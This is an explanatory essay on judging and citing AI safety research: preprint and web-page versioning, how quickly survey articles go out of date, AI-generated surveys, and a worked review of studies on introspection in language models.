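Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, estimated that after at least two years, 70% of preprints on arXiv and 51% of those on PsyArXiv, the psychology server, had been published. These figures may be too high because, where a server had no record of a published version, Miura and Sakata looked for an article with the same first author and a similar title. Two ten-word titles with four words in common would count as similar, so some matches may be different papers by the same person. Based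 on arXiv's own records, the share is only 46.5%, which is probably too low because many authors never update them.

They mainly studied whether long-established journals, mostly in biology and medicine, cite preprints that never get published. The share of articles citing at least one such preprint grew quickly after 2013 and peaked at nearly 19% in 2021. But journals still cited preprints 10 to 20 times less often than the number of preprints would predict, and their willingness to do so had fallen by about half by 2022. So a psychologist who cites an unreviewed preprint is doing what some authors in established journals do, though a referee may still object.

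### Does an informal update count as a paper?

People who compare how much safety research each company does have to decide which web pages to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers searched arXiv for keywords in titles and added whatever the companies' websites presented as papers, including Anthropic's Circuits Updates.

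Arthur Conmy, a research engineer on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected that the tally left out DeepMind blog posts of comparable standard. One was the April 2024 progress update with DeepMind's tests of ghost grads. Conmy also listed several papers that the search had missed, including two Conmy co-wrote, which introduced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers replied that they preferred to accept each company's view of what counts as a paper.

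That rule is easy to apply, but it favours the company that uses the word "paper" most freely. Anthropic has 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the tally. It published two Circuits Updates in 2023 and eight in 2024, so updates could account for a good part of the 12. It would be fairer to give one total with informal updates and one without.

The tally's heading for interpretability gives 19 papers, and the figure of 17 is probably left over from before a correction. The original version is still on arXiv, so anyone who quotes the tally should name the version.

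### How to cite a page that may change

If a reviewed version exists, it is usually the best one to cite, but its claims may differ from the preprint's, so the scholar should read it first. If the scholar's argument depends on something that appears only in the preprint, the reference list should include both versions, with the preprint's version number.

A scholar citing a lab web page should save a copy in a public web archive on the day they read it. The reference can then give the original address, the archived copy and the date. An access date alone doesn't show what was on the page that day. Interactive diagrams may not work in the archived copy, so a PDF is worth keeping as well.

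The sections of an informal update often have different authors, so the reference should name the section. A good reference to the corrected recipe would credit Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, give the section title "Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques" and the source, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025, and mention that the scholar read it after the correction. Scholars should also state any important value in their own paper. If the group in the example had stated its range, nobody would need the old page.

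Repositories are a more permanent solution, but mainly for a scholar's own work. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, accepts preprints, data and software from Stanford scholars. CERN's *DOI versioning* describes a system that gives each version its own DOI and another to the work as a whole. CERN recommends citing the DOI for the specific version in most cases.

Each time AI companies change an article, they could deposit a copy in a repository that preserves every version. They could still publish and correct their work immediately, and readers could cite a version that won't change. The journal Distill already let readers see how its articles had changed.

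Researchers could measure how much page changes harm citations now by saving every research page on the main labs' websites once a month for two years. They would take 400 citations to those pages from papers published in that time and check whether the current page supports each claim as well as the saved one did. If about 5% of the citations failed, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. They should also check 400 citations to numbered arXiv versions in the same way, because some citations don't support the claim even when the text has never changed.

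## Do survey articles show the current state of a subfield?

A survey, or review article, summarises and organises the existing research on a subject, and in most fields outsiders start there. A good one would save a newcomer from finding, archiving and citing dozens of separate web pages. Researchers who publish on the web doubt that surveys work in AI safety, because they expect a survey to describe last year's methods by the time it comes out. Those who favour peer review can reply that a careful account of last year's methods is a better starting point than fifty blog posts. Separately, arXiv's moderators complain that many of the surveys they receive add almost nothing.

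### What a newcomer gets from a survey

Surveys help most immediately with vocabulary. Transcoder papers call a block of neurons an MLP. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the same block a feedforward network. It uses "representation" and "activation" interchangeably, and reserves "neuron" for a number that has passed through a nonlinear step such as a ReLU. It also presents all the methods in one notation, so readers can compare them without translating.

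Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers don't agree on what "feature" or "mechanistic interpretability" means. By their definition, a mechanistic study must look inside the model and change something there to see what happens. A study that only uses a probe to read a concept from the activations is descriptive, because it shows just a correlation. The study becomes mechanistic if researchers also alter the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the model behaves differently.

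Surveys also connect new methods with older ones. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to 1996 work on sparse coding, and note that Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal activations of a language network in 1991. Some psychologists and neuroscientists will know this earlier work better than the people now building on it.

A newcomer looking for a project can start from open questions, which make up most of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. Barez and colleagues think the most pressing question is how to evaluate an interpretability method, since researchers often accept an explanation because it sounds plausible. They also describe eight earlier surveys that can serve as a reading list, including one for beginners by Rai and colleagues and one on sparse autoencoders by Shu and colleagues.

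### How long medical reviews last

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI safety surveys go out of date, but there is a good study of medical reviews. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for later evidence that would justify an update. Evidence counted if, for example, it changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or gave new information about harm.

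Half of the reviews went at least 5.5 years (95% interval 4.6 to 7.6) before needing an update. But 23% needed one within two years, and 7% were already out of date when they were published. The delay between the literature search and publication was part of the problem. Only 4% of reviews went out of date within a year of the end of their search, compared with 15% within a year of publication.

These figures are close to what a steady rate of decay would produce. If half of all reviews are still current after $m$ years, the share still current after $t$ years is

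$$2^{-t/m}$$

With $m=5.5$, that gives 78% after two years, and Shojania and colleagues observed 77%.

Medical reviewers are slow to update their reviews. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* covers 8,141 reviews of treatments published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Of these, 63% had never been updated, and the rest had taken a median of almost five years to update. According to *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, 15 reviews took a median of about two years to update even though new trials had appeared within a year.

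### Checking the dates of AI surveys

Two methods are good markers of how current a survey is. Attribution graphs date from March 2025, and GRPO dates from February 2024 but became prominent in January 2025. An interpretability survey that omits attribution graphs, or a post-training survey that omits GRPO, lacks a method that newcomers will encounter in their first week of reading.

Four of the surveys below are about interpretability. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), one of the first surveys to connect those two subjects. *AI Alignment* (2023) covers the whole alignment field, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains post-training methods up to GRPO and its extensions.

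| Survey | First public | Newest work covered | Includes the marker? | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment* | October 2023 | 2023, in the first version | Neither existed yet | Yes, sixth version in April 2025 |
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | Early 2024, in the first version | No attribution graphs | Yes, in August 2024 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Spring 2024 | Spring 2024 | No attribution graphs | Yes, a second version on 2 May 2024 |
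| *Open Problems* | January 2025 | About the end of 2024 | No attribution graphs | None known |
| *A First-Principles Derivation* | June 2026 | At least April 2026 | GRPO and its extensions | None known |
| Barez and colleagues | November 2026 | Mid-2026 | Attribution graphs | None known |

The May 2024 version of Ferrando and colleagues' primer includes none of the six interpretability methods that followed SAEs, because the first appeared a month later. *Open Problems* came out too early to include four of them. A new method doesn't make a survey wrong, though, and Shojania and colleagues would have counted one as a reason to update only if it changed what a reader should conclude. The tests of early 2025, in which SAE classifiers did worse than simple probes, come closer to meeting that standard. A survey that recommended SAEs in spring 2024 for detecting known concepts would have needed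 an update within a year.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is much more current. It has sections on transcoders, crosscoders and weight-sparse training, and cites the papers on attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders. It even includes the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic had published only four months earlier. A newcomer in December 2026 would find it very up to date but long, with about 128 pages of main text and another 50 of references.

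Part of the November survey was out of date within weeks. It describes six research orientations, including "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which looks for methods that help with safety soon. In early December, Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards the pragmatic kind. The survey's descriptions of the two orientations are still accurate, but a reader can't use it to find out which one a particular lab now prefers.

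In post-training, a recent survey can be out of date on part of its subject. *A Brief Overview* (May 2026), on a form of distillation in which a model learns from itself, explains GRPO as background and calls it "cutting-edge", more than two years after GRPO appeared. Its formula mixes versions of GRPO. It still averages over the tokens of each answer, as the 2024 original did, but omits the original's KL penalty. For readers who want to know how GRPO works in detail, the original paper and the revisions are better sources for the formula.

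Narrower surveys can appear quickly. *A First-Principles Derivation* cites an April 2026 survey of on-policy distillation by Mingyang Song and Mao Zheng. DeepSeek released its V4 models, which it trained with this method, the same month. The paper also cites at least four other surveys of reinforcement learning or alignment for language models, so a newcomer has to choose among surveys too.

### What surveys do with unreviewed work

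Survey authors have to decide whether to include preprints and company web pages. The usual advice is to keep to peer-reviewed work, which would exclude many of the main papers in AI safety.

A survey from another field shows how hard it is to be both current and reliable. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that let people explore charts and maps by talking to a language model. It follows PRISMA, a standard checklist for systematic reviews. Its analysis includes 45 peer-reviewed papers but only three of the 78 papers identified on arXiv, and it marks those three with a special symbol.

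Brossier and colleagues removed some of the 75 missing preprints because they fell below the standard of their field's journals and others because they were outside the survey's subject. Several more came out in reviewed venues while the survey was under way, so it lists them as published.

Brossier and colleagues argue that a survey could be out of date before it appears if it excludes all preprints, because new models and datasets replace old ones within months. They suggest that the PRISMA checklist may need revising to deal with this.

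Searching arXiv would not be enough to cover AI safety research. Brossier and colleagues searched arXiv and six databases of published work, and none is designed to index articles that exist only on a company's website, such as *Towards Monosemanticity*. A psychologist who searched for work on SAEs in the same way could follow every step of the checklist and still miss that article, but would find it in minutes by following the references in recent papers.

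Barez and colleagues cite preprints, technical reports and blog posts in their survey. They colour citations orange if the work is formally published and green if it has not been through formal peer review. They warn that green is not a sign of poor quality, because some of this work has been thoroughly checked inside a research organisation. More surveys should colour their citations, because it lets a newcomer see at a glance how much of a section rests on unreviewed work. The colours can go out of date, though, when a preprint is accepted.

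### Surveys written by AI

A newcomer who searches arXiv for a survey may find several on the same narrow topic. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare this to an attack that disables a website by flooding it with requests. They collected 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The number rose every year, and faster after ChatGPT came out. So did the number of people who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. In one case, at least five reviews appeared in about a month on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models with other software.

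Lin and colleagues also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic. On average, any two surveys shared 60 to 70% of their references. Lin and colleagues suspect the survey writers relied on the same AI tools, but two careful people surveying a small topic will also cite many of the same papers. The overlap therefore suggests more strongly that the tenth survey adds little than that AI wrote it.

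Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's claim that AI-written text is especially common in surveys. (Elazar also co-wrote the November interpretability survey.) They used a language model to separate reviews (including position papers) from other research, then estimated how many papers in each group were AI-generated, mostly from the titles and abstracts. The table gives their estimates for computer science from two detectors.

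| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, word-frequency method | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, word-frequency method | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews, commercial detector | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, commercial detector | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The exact percentages are doubtful. The word-frequency method initially classified 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022 as AI-generated, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this. But both detectors show that AI-written text is more common in reviews and that it is increasing everywhere.

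arXiv was therefore right about the rate, but reviews are a small part of what it receives. Over the whole period, the corrected estimates were 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers. If 100 of every 1,000 papers are reviews, that means about 21 AI-generated reviews and 126 other AI-generated papers. Elazar and Antoniak likewise estimate that there are almost six times as many of the others. A rule against unreviewed surveys leaves most of the AI-written papers where they are.

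The rule also affects honest authors more in some subjects than in others. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of the Computers and Society category but only 2% of Computer Vision. Elazar and Antoniak found that safety was one of the topics with a much higher share of these papers, so the rule probably affects AI safety more than most of computer science.

A newcomer can't reliably tell from the prose whether an AI wrote a survey, but that matters less than whether the authors know the subject. A newcomer can check whether they have published their own research on it, and whether they ever call one method better than another or a result doubtful. According to research that Lin and colleagues cite, AI-generated surveys tend to miss influential papers and over-cite obscure ones. Looking up five references, including two surprising ones, takes ten minutes.

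### The wait for peer review

Since October 2025, arXiv has required proof that a journal or conference has accepted a computer science survey before posting it. The Decoder reports that arXiv doesn't regard this as a new policy, because surveys were never an official category and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. The wait for acceptance can be seven months for a conference or up to two years for a journal.

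Suppose, as a guess, that the median AI safety survey stays current for one year after its authors finish reading. Assuming exponential decay, a seven-month wait between that point and publication would leave a third of surveys out of date when published, and a two-year wait would leave three quarters out of date. In medicine, where half of reviews stay current for at least 5.5 years, a two-year wait would leave fewer than a quarter out of date.

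An interpretability survey that covered papers up to June 2025 and was accepted a year later would omit weight-sparse transformers, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. Its authors could add these while revising, but referees would then have to judge new sections that nobody else had checked.

Recent overviews such as *A First-Principles Derivation* and *A Brief Overview* are on arXiv despite the rule. Journals or conferences may have accepted them first, or moderators may not have classified them as surveys.

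### Surveys that their authors keep updating

Medical researchers deal with slow updates by writing living reviews, surveys that they update on a stated schedule as new studies appear. Lin and colleagues propose a similar format for computer science, called Dynamic Live Surveys. A community would maintain each survey in a repository that keeps every version. Software would suggest additions, and people would decide which to accept. This would work only if someone kept updating the survey after the initial enthusiasm faded, but academic careers reward writing a new survey more than repeatedly revising an old one.

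*AI Alignment* has been revised unusually often, with six versions between 30 October 2023 and 4 April 2025. The paper also promises continued updates to a companion website with tutorials and collections of papers. But a newer version of a survey doesn't necessarily cover newer research, because it may only correct some references. Readers can check by finding the newest paper cited in the section that matters to them. Even the sixth version of *AI Alignment* came out only days after attribution graphs were introduced, too soon for a considered judgement of them.

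The International AI Safety Report has a schedule closer to that of a living review. Roughly 100 experts write it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and about 30 governments back it. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a year was too long to wait, the team published two shorter updates in between, in October 2025 on what AI systems could do and in November on safeguards. The report is for policymakers, so it is useful for learning which risks experts take seriously and how strong the evidence is, but not for learning technical skills such as how to train an SAE.

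For an overview of who is working on what, a newcomer can use the yearly *Shallow review of technical AI safety*. The 2025 edition, a project of Arb Research, covers blog posts as well as papers, so it includes work that a database search would miss. It comes with a spreadsheet of research agendas and papers, and its authors offered to correct mistakes and omissions that readers pointed out in the comments. They acknowledge that they mostly capture work that is already clear enough to write up as a paper. The review covers far too many projects to examine the evidence for each. It also omits natural language autoencoders, which did not yet exist when it came out in December 2025.

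The best continuously updated source on post-training is probably Nathan Lambert's *The RLHF Book*, which began as a free website and explains reward models, PPO, DPO and GRPO in the same notation. Lambert revises chapters as methods change and keeps the source text on GitHub, where readers can see earlier versions. But because the book has one main author, its judgements about which methods matter reflect less of a consensus than those of a survey with 27 authors.

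### Which parts age slowly

The mathematics of a model ages very slowly as long as people use the same kind of model. In a transformer, each attention block and feedforward block adds its output to a running total, which the model then multiplies by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token. Ferrando and colleagues write these scores as

$$\Big(\sum \text{attention outputs}+\sum \text{feedforward outputs}+\text{input}\Big)W_U$$

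Multiplying each part separately gives the same result, so researchers can measure how much each block contributes directly to a token's score. If the attention blocks add 2 to the score for "Austin", the feedforward blocks add 3.5 and the input subtracts 0.5, the total is 5. In practice, a rescaling step before the last multiplication makes this slightly more complicated. Attribution graphs still depend on this idea, which is older than the 2024 primer.

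| Part of a survey | How quickly it dates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and basic mathematics | Over many years | The running total inside a transformer |
| History and older methods | Hardly at all | Sparse coding in 1996 |
| Open problems | Over a few years, though some close suddenly | How to tell whether an explanation is faithful |
| Judgements of how useful a method is | Within about a year | SAEs before and after the tests of 2025 |
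| Lists of the newest methods | Within months | Interpretability methods after SAEs |
| Recommended settings | Within months | Anthropic's three remedies for dead features |
| What each lab is working on | Without warning | Anthropic's change of priorities |

A newcomer can therefore read a two-year-old survey for the parts in the first three rows and use newer sources for the rest. For interpretability in late 2026, they could read Ferrando and colleagues for the mathematics, the relevant chapters of Barez and colleagues for the methods, and then whatever the labs have published since July.

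Researchers could measure these rates by repeating Shojania and colleagues' study on 100 AI safety surveys from 2023 to 2026. They would list some definitions, findings, recommendations and open problems from each survey, and ask specialists every six months whether a reader could still rely on them. Shojania and colleagues list the lack of specialist judgements as a limitation of their medical study. Researchers should count time from the end of each survey's literature search, so that they can measure the delay from peer review separately. With the same relative precision as in medicine, a median of 12 months would have a 95% interval from about 10 to 17 months. That would be precise enough to show whether a survey that takes a year to appear in a journal is still worth reading for its recommendations.

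## A worked case: finding out what is known about introspection in language models

Suppose a cognitive psychologist sees Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) in early November and wants to know what researchers have established about introspection in language models. Introspection means noticing and describing one's own mental states. A survey is a reasonable place to start, and October's *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as "mixed". The psychologist has to read the research itself to learn which results support introspection and which don't.

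### Read the original, including its limits

Quanta's story starts with an Anthropic experiment that Lindsey (2025) described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A model trained on human writing can describe an inner life convincingly even without access to its own activations, so Lindsey put a known concept into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed.

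To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The experiment then added this pattern $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$v_{\text{bread}}=a_{\text{bread}}-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{w}a_w\qquad\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,v_{\text{bread}}$$

The prompt told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say yes before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because the injection also makes a model talk about the concept, so the model could work out that something was odd by reading its own answer. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as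 "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that something was odd.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so the 95% interval around 20% runs from about 11% to 33%. Picking the best combination also tends to inflate the figure, although a slightly different prompt still gave 18%. No false alarms in $n$ trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about

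$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

which is 3% for 100 trials.

Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make the model say yes. They didn't when the model was asked 20 unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. But detecting the injected concept depended on the prompt explaining the set-up. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

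The article states its limits more openly than the headlines did. The model usually failed, the mechanism might be shallow and narrow, and the model may have made up details such as how a thought felt. The experiments also relied on injected concepts, which models never meet in ordinary use. Lindsey took no position on subjective experience. Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a model to represent the fact that it is having a thought about bread, for example, and not just to have an urge to say "bread". The experiments did not show this directly.

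Press reports included some of these points. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* gave the 20% figure and quoted Lindsey's remark that the ability "emerged without training". The quote means that nobody had trained the models for this task, but a hurried reader could take it to mean more.

### Check whether the text has changed

The web page has a revision log, and Lindsey thanks Derek Shiller for inspiring a control experiment added in a revision. The abstract's wording also differs between the January arXiv version (Lindsey, 2026), which attributes "some functional introspective awareness" to models, and the current web page, which has "some functional awareness". Copies of the page from 4 August and 10 September 2026 are the same length, so there were probably no large edits between those dates.

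The main results are the same in both versions. But "introspective" is the disputed word, so a psychologist who quotes the abstract should say which version it comes from.

### Follow the citations forward

Some later papers cite the 2025 web page and others cite the 2026 arXiv version, so the psychologist needs to search for both. An early follow-up is Vogel's December 2025 blog post, *Small models can introspect, too*. It reports that injections made "yes" more likely in a small open model, but by too little to notice in ordinary answers.

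In February, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reported a replication in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Giving that model a document about introspection improved its accuracy, but the same document reduced a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A result from one prompt and one model may therefore not hold for others.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed in March. In a forum summary, Macar and Yang reported that open models detected injections at modest rates without false alarms, but that models could not do this before post-training. These results are useful evidence about where the ability comes from, but the paper is not an independent replication because Lindsey advised the project and is a co-author.

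### Find an independent replication

The best independent test is *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin. They ran almost 88,000 injection trials on two large open models. Lederman had commented on a draft of Lindsey's article, but the team used different models and added its own controls.

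| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 50 | 821 | 821 |
| Detects an injection | At least 20% | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detects it and names the concept | About 20% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Each percentage is the highest at any layer. Qwen's 53.9% is not comparable with Claude's 20%, because Lindsey counted a trial only if the model also named the concept. Even the third row is only roughly comparable, because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers, which raises their rates, and averaged over several strengths, which probably lowers them.

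"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses at the injected concept and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models could partly identify it. Other experiments also separated detection from naming. When the injection stopped before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the answer included the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a middle or late layer. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

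Their controls were harder to pass than Lindsey's. Under injection at one layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it claimed to detect real injections 54% of the time on average. A tendency to agree with strange suggestions could therefore explain much of the 54%, though probably not all.

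At many other layers, Qwen was about as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. An earlier version of the paper treated the layers where this did not happen as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. Lederman and Mahowald then found that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that long prompts about Qwen itself also produced few reports. They explain in an appendix why they lost confidence in their first interpretation. Someone relying on a saved copy of the earlier version could cite a claim that Lederman and Mahowald no longer defend.

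### Read the critics

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) identifies a confound in Lindsey's experiment. The model's state is unusual on every injection trial and normal on every other trial, so a model that detects only that something is odd will give the same answers as one that detects that someone changed its activations.

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but the researchers don't alter its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. They may have been detecting anomalies in general. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could also detect injections, but few people would call that introspection.

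Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Claude, because outsiders can't inject anything into it. Their criticism also does not refute the basic observation. Much of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey had already suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call it introspection. They compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of people who make up explanations for their own behaviour.

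A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, goes further and argues that open models fail two of Lindsey's own criteria. It claims that the models produce words that happen to match their internal state, without first being aware of that state.

Some researchers tried to avoid yes-bias by asking the model where an injection was. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a model read nine sentences, one of them with altered activations, and had to pick out that sentence. At the most favourable layer, a fully pretrained OLMo model with 32 billion parameters was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. At another layer, it was right only 37.7% of the time.

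Rubin and colleagues then trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations. The probe was right 98.3% of the time early in pretraining, when the model itself was still guessing. It even scored 37.2% on a network with random, untrained weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can locate it without any general ability to examine its own computation. (This doesn't prove that the model uses the same trace as the probe.)

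The OLMo result also complicates the claim that introspection comes from post-training, because this model had not been post-trained. Both findings could still be right, since locating a change is a different task from reporting one unprompted.

### Look for a reviewed version

The search found no peer-reviewed version of Lindsey's article. The ICLR 2026 site lists the paper by Macar and colleagues twice, with different abstracts. This suggests it was presented at workshops, which usually review less strictly than the main conference, but the listings aren't conclusive. The references in a later paper suggest that the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper by Singh and colleagues. A psychologist who needs a reviewed source would need to confirm this in the conference's list of accepted papers.

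### See what the same lab did next

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026; corresponding author Lindsey) on 6 July 2026. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control, and that most of the brain's activity stays outside this workspace.

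Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for a similar division in language models. They report that a small set of representations, the "J-space", is available for report, control and flexible reasoning, while a much larger amount of processing is automatic. This partly answers the complaint that injections are unnatural, because the lens can read concepts the model represents without any injection.

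The model's ability to talk about the concepts the lens selects is weaker evidence about introspection than it may seem. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens selects concepts by their average effect on what the model later writes, so it is not very surprising that the model can talk about them. The findings about control and reasoning are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, but some headlines announced that Anthropic had found consciousness, as the explainer *J-Space* (2026) noted a week later.

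Outside researchers did scrutinize the article before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache say they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June, during which Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. The psychologist can read their commentary in full.

Two other recent papers suggest that models seldom report what happens inside them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models by changing words in their answers while they were still writing. All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change, but almost none reported tampering. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error, but without that training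 it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### Write a dated summary

The psychologist can now separate what researchers have observed from what they think it means. The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each claim is to be true, as of 5 December 2026.

| Claim | Type | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
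| Some models report injected concepts more often than they give false alarms | Observation | 97% | Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald |
| Large open models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept | Observation | 95% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| These reports reflect more than a tendency to say yes | Interpretation | 80% | Lederman and Mahowald, Rubin and colleagues |
| Post-training produces most of the ability to report an injection | Interpretation | 65% | Macar and colleagues |
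| Open models can reliably tell a change to their activations from an odd prompt | Interpretation | 15% | Singh and colleagues |
| Models can reliably explain their own reasoning | Interpretation | 5% | None of these experiments shows it |

The table has no row for consciousness because none of these experiments tests for subjective experience. The fifth claim covers only open models, and the most useful next experiment would be to run the gaslight condition on Claude. Anthropic would have to run it or give outsiders access. If Claude could tell the two conditions apart, Singh and colleagues' main objection would no longer apply to the original result, although they would still want evidence of a separate monitoring mechanism.

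### What the search took, and where it could have gone wrong

The search collected 28 documents, but they represent only 21 separate works. Four were versions or announcements of Lindsey's article, four presented the paper by Macar and colleagues, and two presented the global workspace research. Five works provide most of the evidence in the table: Lindsey's original article, the replication by Lederman and Mahowald, the criticism by Singh and colleagues, the study of mechanisms, and the OLMo experiment. A psychologist could read those five carefully in two or three days.

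A keyword search could easily have led to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which is peer-reviewed and has "introspection" in its title. It tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, which is a different question from Lindsey's. Someone who insisted on reviewed sources might have found it first and taken it as support for Lindsey's claim.

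Stopping the search in March, after several replications but before the gaslight experiment, would also have misled the psychologist. This summary may still miss relevant work, because papers use different terms for the same ability, such as "metacognition", "self-report" and "steering awareness". The OLMo and pain papers came out in November, so the psychologist should repeat the citation search before submitting anything that relies on the table.
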